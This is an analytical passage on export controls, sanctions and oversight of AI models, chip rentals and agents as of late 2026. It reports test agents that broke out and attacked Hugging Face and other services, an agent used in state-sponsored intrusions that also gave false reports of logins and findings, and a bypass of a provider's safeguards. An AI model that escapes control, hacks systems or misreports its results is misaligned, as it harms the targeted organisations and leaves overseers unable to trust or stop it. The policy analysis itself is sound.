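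Adapters can do much of what full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples if they covered all the model's layers. In reinforcement learning, even an adapter of rank 1 matched it. Thinking Machines sells adapter training, so it had an interest in this result. The researchers also reported that adapters fell behind when the training data exceeded their capacity. Similarly, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues found that models trained with adapters of ordinary rank learned less programming and mathematics than fully fine-tuned models, but kept more of their other abilities.

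Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer questions, some of which required facts it did not already know. It learned the answers to those questions more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions falsely. A customer who wants a model to know this year's price list will usually get better results by pasting the list into the prompt.

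Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, whether or not the customer intends it.

This evidence suggests that a fine-tuning customer's results depend heavily on the original model. A customer who fine-tunes a strong closed model may get better work from it than from any model she could download, but only while the provider gives her access. To keep the fine-tuned model, she has to start from an open-weight model, which may be weaker.

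### The one-third guideline

A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model can itself become a provider under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens if the firm modifies the model using more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original.

Suppose the firm in Lyon that answers mechanics' questions about pumps fine-tunes a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token. The model's developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is 3 × 10²⁴. The firm has 10,000 past exchanges with mechanics, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and trains on them three times. The training takes

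6 × 50 billion × 30 million = 9 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about one part in 330,000 of the limit. To become a provider through fine-tuning, the firm would have to train on 10 trillion tokens, far more than anybody has ever written about pumps.

The firm often will not know how much computing power the developer used. If it cannot estimate the figure, the Commission lets it use a limit of one third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model that poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ for one that does not. A firm that exceeds the limit has to document only its own modification, including the data it added. The Commission acknowledged that few firms would exceed the limit at first.

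This limit is a sensible way to decide who should write documentation, because it spares thousands of small firms from describing a model they did not build. But it is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Muennighoff and colleagues used far less than a ten-thousandth of the limit for their model. A firm could give a model a new and dangerous skill with that little computing power without becoming the model's provider, though it might still have duties for the finished application.

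### Renting the chips instead

A company that rents chips is not limited to the models a provider offers. It gets a login to a set of servers and copies its own training data and software onto them. The training program saves the weights every few hours in case a machine fails. When training ends, the company downloads the last saved copy, and the owner can rent the chips to somebody else.

A government that wants to keep the tenant from gaining a lasting ability in this way has to act before the training ends.

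Renting became important because of how the United States restricts chips. BIS has controlled exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it revised those controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, BIS has also required a licence to send the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, and it repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre owned by someone else.

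Megaspeed International, for example, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The chips never entered China, and under BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing, renting them out was not an export.

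### The guidance of May 2025

BIS first addressed this kind of training in guidance it published on 13 May 2025. The guidance concerned companies that supply chips to cloud providers abroad. Such a company may need a licence if it knows the provider will use the chips to train a model for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

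BIS applied the same reasoning to chips that were already abroad. Under the EAR, a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country counts as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. A cloud provider that turned its chips over to such a project might therefore need a licence as well. An American who helped with the training might also need one.

The guidance did not restrict most rentals because it depended on what the cloud provider or chip supplier knew about the model's purpose. A Chinese laboratory that rented a thousand chips to train a chatbot would not have told the provider about a military purpose, and might not have had one, even if the chatbot could later be useful to an army.

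BIS has also restricted remote access through the terms of individual licences. When it set conditions in January 2026 for selling certain chips to China, it required the recipient to screen customers and prevent "unauthorized remote access", according to a notice in the Federal Register. BIS could require this without classifying the access as an export because the seller already needed a licence for the chips.

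### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would regulate remote use directly (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*).

The bill defines remote access, in essence, as a foreign person's use of a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, to reach an item under US jurisdiction from another location. It would let BIS control such access the way it controls exports. BIS would still have to write rules stating which items and users need a licence.

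Software is also an item, so the idea is not limited to chips. If the bill became law, BIS would have a much stronger argument for requiring a licence to use a hosted model, as Lutnick did in June. According to Wise, though, the House was mainly thinking of foreign adversaries, and a developer in Toronto is not one.

The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), by analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted on 12 November that the bill or something similar would advance, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the main defender of the loosest controls, had just resigned. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the bill among upcoming legislation. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to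 start again.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted without waiting for the Senate, using its existing powers over the chips themselves. Its rule on remote computing took effect on 19 November 2026. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case.

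Suppose a company in Malaysia is building a data centre with 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips and plans to rent 500 of them to a laboratory in Hangzhou. If the American supplier knows of the plan, it needs a licence to send the chips. In this case the chips do cross a border, and BIS treats the rental as the purpose of the shipment.

Now suppose that the chips arrive lawfully and the company rents all of them to a Japanese carmaker. A year later the carmaker leaves, and the Hangzhou laboratory starts renting 500 of them. The chips stay in the same data centre, but their use has changed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must now obtain a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

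In the second case BIS comes close to licensing access itself, because the only change is who can log in. But the legal basis is still a transfer of chips inside a foreign country, which explains a large gap in the rule. If the same laboratory rents 500 chips in Ohio, the rule does not apply, because nobody has exported the chips or transferred them within a foreign country. If BIS had declared remote access to be an export, the Ohio rental would have been the most obvious example. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

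The rule's treatment of data centres with existing Chinese customers also fits this reading. A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". BIS is mainly threatening to withhold future chips from the data centre, an indirect threat it would not need if remote access were itself an illegal export. BIS also makes assertions in the rule about whether earlier deployments of this kind were lawful, but Morrison Foerster considers those assertions contestable.

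The rule applies according to who owns the customer, wherever the user is. It treats a Chinese company's London subsidiary as Chinese, but not a British company's engineer in Shanghai. The provider therefore has to find out who owns its customers, directly or indirectly. Putting an American chip into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule. Morrison Foerster report that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

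The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips for this purpose. The exception may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train a language model, and many companies that rent out chips, like the one in BIS's 2009 opinion, cannot see what their customers run.

A second requirement concerns smuggling. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the tenant is. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The exemption covers only this second licence requirement, so an American company with a data centre in Singapore would still need a licence to get chips for a large Chinese tenant.

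### Twelve million in chips

BIS defines "significant" computing power as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. For a single chip, this figure is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Many chips can work with numbers of different lengths, so BIS uses the length that gives the highest result. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a company renting out H100s passes the threshold with its 758th chip. The following table uses Nvidia's approximate specifications, which vary slightly by server.

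| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits per operation | Performance per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 223 |

The 500 B200s in Malaysia come to 18,000,000, which is 50% more than the threshold. If the laboratory rented 300 instead, the total would be 10,800,000, and the rental would not need a licence under this part of the rule.

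A customer renting B300s reaches the limit with a third fewer chips than one renting B200s, although the B300 is no faster at 16-bit arithmetic. Each B300 counts for more toward the limit because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use more for running models than for training them. The limit is therefore stricter for the B300 than its usefulness for training would justify.

BIS's measure also doesn't account for how long chips are rented. A laboratory needs a provider with a licence to rent 600 B200s for a week, but not to rent 300 for a year, which gives it 26 times as much computing.

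A tenant just below the threshold has 757 H100s. If training runs at 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical 16-bit speed, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The model that the Lyon firm fine-tuned originally took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the tenant would need nearly a year to train one like it. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The rule therefore seems well designed to keep Chinese companies from training the largest models on a single rented cluster.

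The threshold does much less to prevent distillation. The same 757 chips could train a student model that uses 50 billion parameters on 14.4 billion tokens of Claude's answers in about four hours. Muennighoff and colleagues used sixteen chips, 2 per cent of the threshold. A Chinese company that already has a good model can still rent enough chips abroad to improve it.

A tenant might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of three data centres. BIS adds these together if a network lets the centres share work and data as a single unit. Training one model across all three would normally require such a network. Without it, the tenant could still train three separate models, or run a finished one for three groups of users.

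It is less clear how a company renting out computing power should count several customers. Morrison Foerster say the threshold applies to computing power for Chinese "companies", while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". Ten unrelated Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would pass the threshold together, but none would come near it alone. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power, and the deadline for comments is 19 January 2027.

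### Objections from the industry

Companies that sell or rent chips object first to the loss of business. Some of that loss began before the rule, when Nvidia told data centres abroad to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports one reaction that this would "definitely hurt business". Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, thinks the rule could directly threaten Nvidia's overseas business.

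By early December, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. The server makers Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects. Some of the affected projects may have had no Chinese tenants, so the rule may also be depriving the region of computing power that BIS had no reason to withhold.

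A broader objection is that the controls help Chinese competitors. Before he resigned, Huang argued for looser controls, saying that American companies competing abroad counter Chinese rivals. A laboratory that cannot rent Nvidia's chips has more reason to buy Chinese ones, which Americans cannot switch off. Patel and colleagues favour some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests.

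Even the Commerce Department seems to have been reluctant to publish the rule. Lutnick had worried that tighter restrictions could escalate the trade war with China, according to Wright. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end".

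Supporters reply that computing power is not an ordinary product. Craig Singleton, quoted in FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), counts cloud infrastructure, along with chips, among America's "strategic assets". BIS argues that if a Chinese company cannot buy a chip because of the model it might train, it makes little sense to let the company train that model on a rented chip.

BIS's argument is hard to answer if one accepts the controls on buying chips. Huang's argument has more force against those controls in general, and it depends on what the customer keeps when the rental ends. A Chinese company that rents chips to serve its chatbot depends on the provider, and an American government could use that dependence. But if the company rents the chips to train a model, it needs the provider only until the training is finished.

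The evidence on smuggling supports the rule's licence requirements for Malaysia and Singapore better than its limits on renting. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Smugglers carried these chips across a border, so limits on renting would not have stopped them, though the licence requirements might have. If smuggling remains easy, limits on renting could even make it more attractive.

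Case-by-case licensing lets BIS distinguish between customers, if it has enough staff to examine them. A provider could apply to keep serving a Chinese carmaker while turning away a laboratory with military clients. But some providers will not have a licence by 17 February. Their customers also know the date, so a laboratory in Hangzhou that is halfway through a training run can download its weights and continue on other chips.

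## Controlled answers and tasks done by agents

A laboratory that rents chips wants a model of its own, but many customers of hosted models want only a single result, such as a technical drawing or a task completed on a computer. Once they have it, they may never need the model again. A government worried about that drawing or task therefore gains little from knowing that the model's weights were not exported.

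### An answer as controlled technology

Suppose an engineer abroad asks an American model how to cast a turbine blade for a fighter jet, and the model gives her a working, unpublished method. She has received no software under BIS's 2014 opinion on app stores, but she has received the method. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argued in December 2025 that American law already controls answers like this one.

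The argument relies on how two sets of rules define the information they control. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover military equipment and the "technical data" people need to design, make or operate it. The EAR cover "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Both definitions depend on what the information is for, and neither mentions who or what wrote it. A schematic for a missile's guidance system is equally useful to an enemy whether it comes from a chatbot or a leaked document.

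The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four leading American developers, with help from an expert who used to classify products under the arms rules. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data for at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to get around the safeguards. They didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct. This leaves some doubt about both the danger and the legal result, because it is hard to call instructions necessary for making something if they don't work.

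Rozenshtein suggested a similar theory for the June order. If "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use hacking software, some of Fable's answers might be exports. This avoids the weakest premise in the government's case, because a customer receives an answer even if she never receives the model. But the theory fits the order badly because, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, Lutnick's letter was about the models and did not mention individual answers.

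### Whether the rules cover a particular answer

An answer can be necessary for making a controlled item without being controlled itself. Many entries on BIS's list cover only know-how that is "required" for the item's controlled features. An explanation of how metal shrinks as it cools would help the engineer make her turbine blade, but it would help equally with making an ordinary saucepan. Since 2022 BIS has also controlled technology for developing certain software that gets past a computer's defences, but it exempts exchanges needed to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Many of the answers that worried officials in June could fall within that exemption or be too general to be controlled.

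British law leads to a similar result for whole models. 3PB's *AI and Intellectual Property*, an article from a London barristers' chambers, concludes that a model can be controlled technology only if it matches a listed specification or conveys information necessary for controlled items. The second possibility matters most for companies that train a model on their own technical drawings. If an aircraft firm in Bristol does this and lets a supplier in Brazil query the model, the answers may repeat the drawings. The firm would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen those answers, because it knows what the model was trained on.

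The rules mostly exclude public information, and models learn from a great deal of it. Just Security gives three reasons why the rules may still cover a model's answers. First, a model can combine scattered facts, or reason beyond them, to produce something that no one has published. Second, the arms rules define the public domain more narrowly than the EAR do, by listing channels such as bookshops, libraries and university research, so information on an open website may be exempt under the EAR but not under the arms rules. Third, giving an answer to one customer does not count as publishing it.

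The last reason is true but doesn't prove much, since repeating a published fact in private does not make it secret again. The first is much stronger. An answer might draw on forty published papers. Each fact in it would be public, but perhaps nobody had picked those facts out from the many that don't help and put them in that order. An American consultant who wrote the same thing for a foreign client would raise the same legal question, but a consultant writes only a few such reports a year, far fewer than a model can.

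### Who exports an answer, and when they could know

Just Security concludes that the exporter of a controlled answer is usually the provider, at least when one company develops the model and serves it. The customer abroad is the recipient, and the provider decides whom to serve and which safeguards to install. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so the provider could be liable even if the customer tricked the model into answering.

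BIS's 2009 opinion supports the opposite view, since under it companies that rent out computing power are not normally the exporters of their customers' results. But those results came from the customers' own programs and data. The provider of a hosted model supplies the content of the answer and charges for it by the token, which makes it more like the consultant than like a company renting out computing power. Just Security's argument seems stronger, although BIS has never said so.

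The provider's main difficulty is knowing in time whether an answer is controlled. An expert may need hours to decide, and the decision also depends on who is asking. Just Security gives the example of a transfer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada, may be a deemed export if it goes to a South African in the United States, and may be illegal for a Russian in Russia. Customers can lie about their nationality and location. A provider could refuse every question about aerospace or advanced manufacturing, but then honest engineers would have little reason to pay for its model.

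The provider could have a second model check each answer on its servers before sending it to the customer. Many services send text while the model is still writing, so they would have to make customers wait, or the first half of a controlled answer could arrive before the second half had been written. Such a check could catch an obvious weapon design, but it could hardly establish whether the same method had already been published, for example in a 1987 metallurgy journal.

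Treating answers as technology can justify a penalty after a model gives a controlled answer, but it doesn't easily justify banning the model beforehand. The Harvard Law Review essay observes that the dangerous answer doesn't exist until a customer asks for it, so before then she has at most potential access to it, which BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a finding that the provider's filters don't work, which was the point Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

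Just Security recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept that no filter will be perfect, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. For a developer's own foreign employees, who may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, it recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence firms already use, which combine staff screening with activity logs. Stricter enforcement could also do harm. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk of them. For example, a developer might avoid asking a foreign virologist to test its model because the answers she needs to see might be controlled.

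### Instructions, a finished tool, or the work itself

Suppose three people abroad each want a shipping company's customer records, which the company has not agreed to share. All three use the same hosted model, and its safeguards fail each time.

The first person gets instructions, which he keeps after the provider closes his account. How useful they are then depends on his skill. If he is a competent programmer, he may have learned something that works on other companies too. Otherwise he will probably get stuck at the first step that doesn't go as described, and he can no longer ask the model for help.

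The second gets a finished program. She can run it a hundred times or sell it to a friend without understanding it. But it does only one thing. It will stop working when the shipping company repairs the flaw it depends on, and she cannot order a new version.

The third person has an agent do the work and bring back the records. He has learned nothing and has no tool, so he can't do the same to a second company without the provider. He depends on the provider more than the other two do. But he has the records, and nobody can make him forget them. If the agent also left him a way into the company's network, he keeps that access until somebody finds it.

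The more the model did for each of these people, the less the law on items tends to cover what they received. The instructions may be technology and the program is software, so in both cases BIS could in principle have listed what crossed the border. The third person received a shipping company's address book, which is not on any control list. China's draft catalogue lists the planning and tool-using software inside some agents, but this is also a control on an item, and a customer who receives only the outcome does not receive that software.

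The same comparison applies to an honest customer. If the developer in Toronto asks how to repair her firm's payment system, she can repair it herself the next time it breaks. If she has an agent repair it, she gets a working system but will need the agent or a colleague next time.

### Agents that acted on other people's systems

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude as an agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. If all thirty or so attacks involved that many decisions, people made about 120 to 180 in total.

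Some security researchers doubted the estimate because Anthropic published few details that outsiders could check. Claude also sometimes reported logins that did not work or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered, so the group had to verify its findings. Even so, the case shows that an agent can help people who already know how to hack, mainly by doing labour for them. Anthropic closed the accounts during its ten-day investigation. The group lost Claude's help but presumably kept whatever it had already copied.

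In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any customer's involvement. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece from a member of Congress, the agents were loose on the internet for four days, got into at least four other services and targeted a customer of another AI company. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The agents chose the target and carried out the attack themselves during a test that people had set.

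Neither case fits the rules on items. In the first, the useful thing that left the United States was a long series of commands, most of them unremarkable individually. In the second, nobody could have exported anything because there was no recipient.

### Rules about helping

Laws on services instead apply when somebody helps a person or project they are forbidden to help. This test suits agents much better, because agents provide help.

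American export law has contained a rule of this kind for years. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, no American person or company may "support" certain foreign activities without a licence. Support includes any contract or service that the American knows "may assist or benefit" the activity. The rule applies whether or not an item moves, regardless of whose software does the work or what share of it the model does. If the 2025 intruders had worked for Chinese military intelligence and Anthropic had kept serving them after it found out, the company would have needed a licence. BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

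The rule also covers support based on public information. One part of section 744.6, on advanced chipmaking, excludes published information, but this exclusion expressly does not limit the general prohibition. An AI agent that helped a foreign laboratory make a nerve agent using information from library books would still be providing support.

The rule has two main limits. It applies only if the provider knows about the activity, and a company with millions of agents at work knows very little about most of them. It also forbids only a short list of activities: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons, and military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. It doesn't cover extortion by a criminal gang or spying by a civilian agency.

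Congress gave BIS the power to extend its controls. The statute in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) let the government control Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services, and a later amendment extended this to foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. BIS proposed to use the wider power in its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), adding military and intelligence users to section 744.6, but the version in force in August 2026 still did not include them.

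Section 744.6 also suggests another way Commerce could have written the June order, because it lets BIS notify a company that a licence is required when an activity "could involve" support for one of the listed users. Commerce would then not have had to call remote use an export. The broad order would still have been hard to defend, since Commerce would have had to explain why a developer in Toronto might be helping Chinese military intelligence. A narrower letter about users in a few countries would have been much easier to defend than the one Lutnick sent.

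The arms rules go further for military work. According to eCFR's *Defense service* (text as of June 2026), a company provides a defence service if it helps a foreign person design, make, repair or use a defence article, whether in the United States or abroad. An agent's redesign of a missile's fins for a foreign army would be covered even if the agent reported only that the redesign had worked. Under section 124.1 of the same regulations, a company may need approval for such help even when it relied only on public information. An answer drawn from forty published papers, which would otherwise fall outside the controls, may therefore need approval, at least if the papers are about weapons.

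But assistance with a defence article does not cover an agent that breaks into a foreign power company with ordinary software, because the agent is not designing or repairing a defence article. In 2024 the State Department reviewed the definition and identified military, cyber and intelligence services that it did not control, or did not control clearly enough. The department's proposed text, which the National Law Review quotes, would have added "consulting" to the kinds of assistance and "disabling, degradation" to the activities a company might help with. The June 2026 version of the definition contains none of those words.

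It is also uncertain whether a provider furnishes assistance when its agent does so without anyone at the company noticing. This question does not arise for a human consultant, who cannot design a missile fin by accident. A court might treat the agent as the provider's instrument, as it would a vending machine that sold something illegal. The provider would answer that it rented out a general tool and the customer did the designing, but this is less convincing the shorter the customer's instructions were.

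### Sanctions on AI services

Sanctions make the provider's task simpler because they mostly depend on who the customer is. Since September 2024, the US Treasury has banned supplying anyone in Russia with cloud-based services for business management software or for design and manufacturing software. A general chatbot does not clearly fit either category, but the ban shows that American law can treat hosted software as something a company provides abroad even though the software stays on the server.

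The European Union's nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia, adopted in October 2025, restricts hosted access to AI models and to the platforms on which customers train, adapt or run them, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025). The package also bans high-performance computing services. The measures apply to services for the Russian government and for companies and other bodies established in Russia.

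The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of answers to common questions, explains what this means in practice. A European company may not let a Russian company send prompts to a hosted model through an API, whether for text, images, translation or code. It also may not fine-tune a model for the Russian company, host a model that the Russian company trained, or rent it graphics processors. Two short clauses of EU law cover hosted queries, fine-tuning and rented chips, which export lawyers have argued about separately.

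This makes a large difference to the Lyon firm that answers questions about pumps. Its program needed no export licence for the bottling plant in Casablanca, because advice on replacing a seal is not controlled. If the plant were in Kazan, the firm could not supply the program at all, because every answer comes from a hosted model. German and Dutch officials would no longer have to agree on whether the firm makes its software available abroad.

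The ban also covers indirect supply. A European provider may normally serve a Russian company's subsidiary in Kazakhstan, but not if the service is really for the parent in Moscow. The provider will find it hard to tell the difference, because a prompt about quarterly sales looks the same whichever office will read the answer. The provider also cannot avoid the ban by supplying Russia through its own subsidiary elsewhere. Related technical assistance is banned too, so a consultant in Warsaw could break the law by connecting a Moscow firm to another company's model.

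National authorities can still permit services for humanitarian work, groups that promote democracy or human rights in Russia, Russian subsidiaries of European companies, and Russians' contributions to international open-source projects. They have to decide case by case, because the Commission says the Union's rules do not allow general permits. The ban on AI services names the government and organisations, so it does not seem to stop a student in Moscow from using a European chatbot at home.

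Agents raise a further difficulty because the European ban is on access to models, and a customer who hires a firm in Tallinn to do a job may have no access to the model the firm uses. If the firm's agent writes a program for a Russian bank and the firm sends only the program, the ban on AI services may not apply. The firm would probably still violate the same article, which also bans writing custom software for Russian companies, along with accounting, engineering, advertising and several other services. A ban on each kind of work remains useful even when nobody can tell whether a person or a model did it.

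A Russian company that downloads a European open-weight model and runs it on its own chips isn't using a hosted service. The Commission's answers do not deal with this case directly. In its answers on tourism, the Commission says that sanctions cover tailored advice for a fee but not publications for the general public. If the same reasoning applies to AI, the Union has banned hosted access, which can be revoked, but still allows access to published weights, which cannot be revoked once downloaded.

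The following table compares the rules on three jobs that an agent might do for a customer abroad while returning only the outcome.

| Rules | Improves a missile for a foreign army | Breaks into a hospital for a criminal in Canada | Keeps the accounts of a Russian company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on exporting items | Only if controlled information or software goes with the outcome | No | No |
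| Section 744.6 on support | For certain countries, if the provider knows and no other agency's rules apply | No | No |
| US arms rules on defence services | Yes | No | No |
| US sanctions on Russia | Only for Russia | No | Yes |
| EU sanctions on Russia | Only for Russia | No | Yes |

The middle column matters because hacking into a hospital is a good example of what people fear from a model like Mythos. Ordinary criminal law forbids it, but that law is aimed at the hacker. No export or services rule requires the provider to refuse him, unless he lives in a restricted country or works for a restricted agency.

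### Informational materials

American sanctions have an exception for information, which Congress created with the Berman Amendment in 1988 and broadened in 1994. The text in *Legislative History Berman Amendment* denies the president power to regulate the export of information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". This is why an American publisher can sell a novel in Tehran. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its answers are arguably informational materials too.

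An answer has a stronger claim to the exception than most things a provider supplies, because a page of text resembles a publication more than almost any other software does. Treasury, however, reads the exception as covering only material that already exists when the deal is made. Under that reading, a finished book qualifies, but a book written to order for a foreign client may not. Almost every answer from a model is written to order, so Treasury could argue that the provider of a chatbot is selling a writing service. The provider could reply that Congress protected information without specifying when it had to be written.

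The exception applies less readily to tasks done by agents. An agent that repairs a payment system or copies a company's records is acting on a computer, and its commands are not publications just because they are text. Of the three people who wanted the shipping company's records, the one with the instructions could rely on the exception most, and the one who hired the agent could hardly rely on it at all.

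The Harvard Law Review essay describes the exception as a limit that the export rules lack, but the statute behind those rules seems to contradict this. Under section 4813(b), Commerce may not use its export powers to regulate any item that the emergency-powers act exempts from the president's control. Legion could therefore have used its argument that Fable was informational material against the June order itself, although the argument had seemed useful mainly for keeping the government from falling back on the emergency-powers act.

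The exception might not have helped Legion much. The Treasury definition in CustomsMobile's *Information or informational materials* excludes material that the government controls for export. This is circular, because export law in turn cannot control material that the exception protects. The definition also still refers to a 1979 export statute that Congress repealed in 2018. A court would probably not conclude that Congress had accidentally lifted export controls on missile blueprints, but explaining why not would take some work.

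Section 4813(b) mentions only the export and transfer of items. As worded, it does not protect a company that supports a foreign weapons programme, even if all the support is text. The company could still invoke the First Amendment, which may give models' outputs some protection, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025). The government would have a strong precedent in reply. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it forbid Americans to give expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted only to teach those groups how to settle disputes peacefully.

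## What each form of access leaves for oversight

However the law classifies a dangerous answer or a break-in by an agent, someone has to notice the harm and stop it. This overseer might be the provider's own safety team, a government office or an outside auditor. The following table shows what the overseer can do if the provider cooperates. For rented chips, the provider is the company that owns the data centre.

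| Form of access | Before: test the model | Before: vet customers | During: log use | During: limit use | After: cut off | After: repair | After: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Yes | No | No | No | No | Only for users who install the fix | No |
| Weights hosted abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the provider controls the machines | Yes | The copy, but not past answers |
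| Hosted queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning through an API | The original model only | Yes | Yes, including the training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes, version by version | No |
| Agents with tools | Yes, but not on every customer's systems | Yes | The commands, but not all their effects | Yes | Yes, for new commands | The model, but not what it changed | No |
| Rented chips | No | Yes | Usually only the amount of computing | The amount of computing | Yes | No | No, if the tenant has copied out the weights |

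A developer can test a model as thoroughly before publishing it as before hosting it, and has more reason to, because it can't correct its mistakes after publication. The provider of a hosted model can miss something and fix it later, as happened with Fable. According to Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. Amazon's researchers still found a way around some of them within days.

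The owner of a data centre cannot test a tenant's model beforehand because the tenant has not trained it yet. Fine-tuning creates a similar problem because each customer's version is a new model that nobody has tested. But the provider can read the examples a customer uploads, which may show her purpose more clearly than scattered prompts would.

Developers can take back almost nothing they have already supplied. A publisher cannot recall a downloaded model, and a provider that hosts its model keeps the model but cannot recall its answers. Closing an account stops an agent from issuing further commands, but a program the agent has already installed keeps running on somebody's computer. The provider's log may then be the best guide to what the owner of that computer should look for.

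Repairing a hosted model also has a drawback, because Anthropic's filters block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic does this deliberately, so that a person who gets just past the filters is still far from anything dangerous. It made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model, and it sends blocked requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique. By Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on added ability, because much weaker models could do the same. A government could still disagree with an assessment made on a shared scale, but its officials would have to say which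 score they disputed.

### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic could not comply selectively with the June order because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider typically knows an account's email address, its payment card and roughly where a request comes from, none of which shows citizenship. Judging by location would misclassify both a French student in Ohio and an American on holiday in Lyon.

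A proper check would have to follow the legal definition of a foreign person. A driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. A passport does, but it wouldn't be enough for an Indian engineer with a green card, who is not a foreign person under the export rules and would also have to prove her immigration status. Even a check that was right 99% of the time would misclassify a million people out of 100 million.

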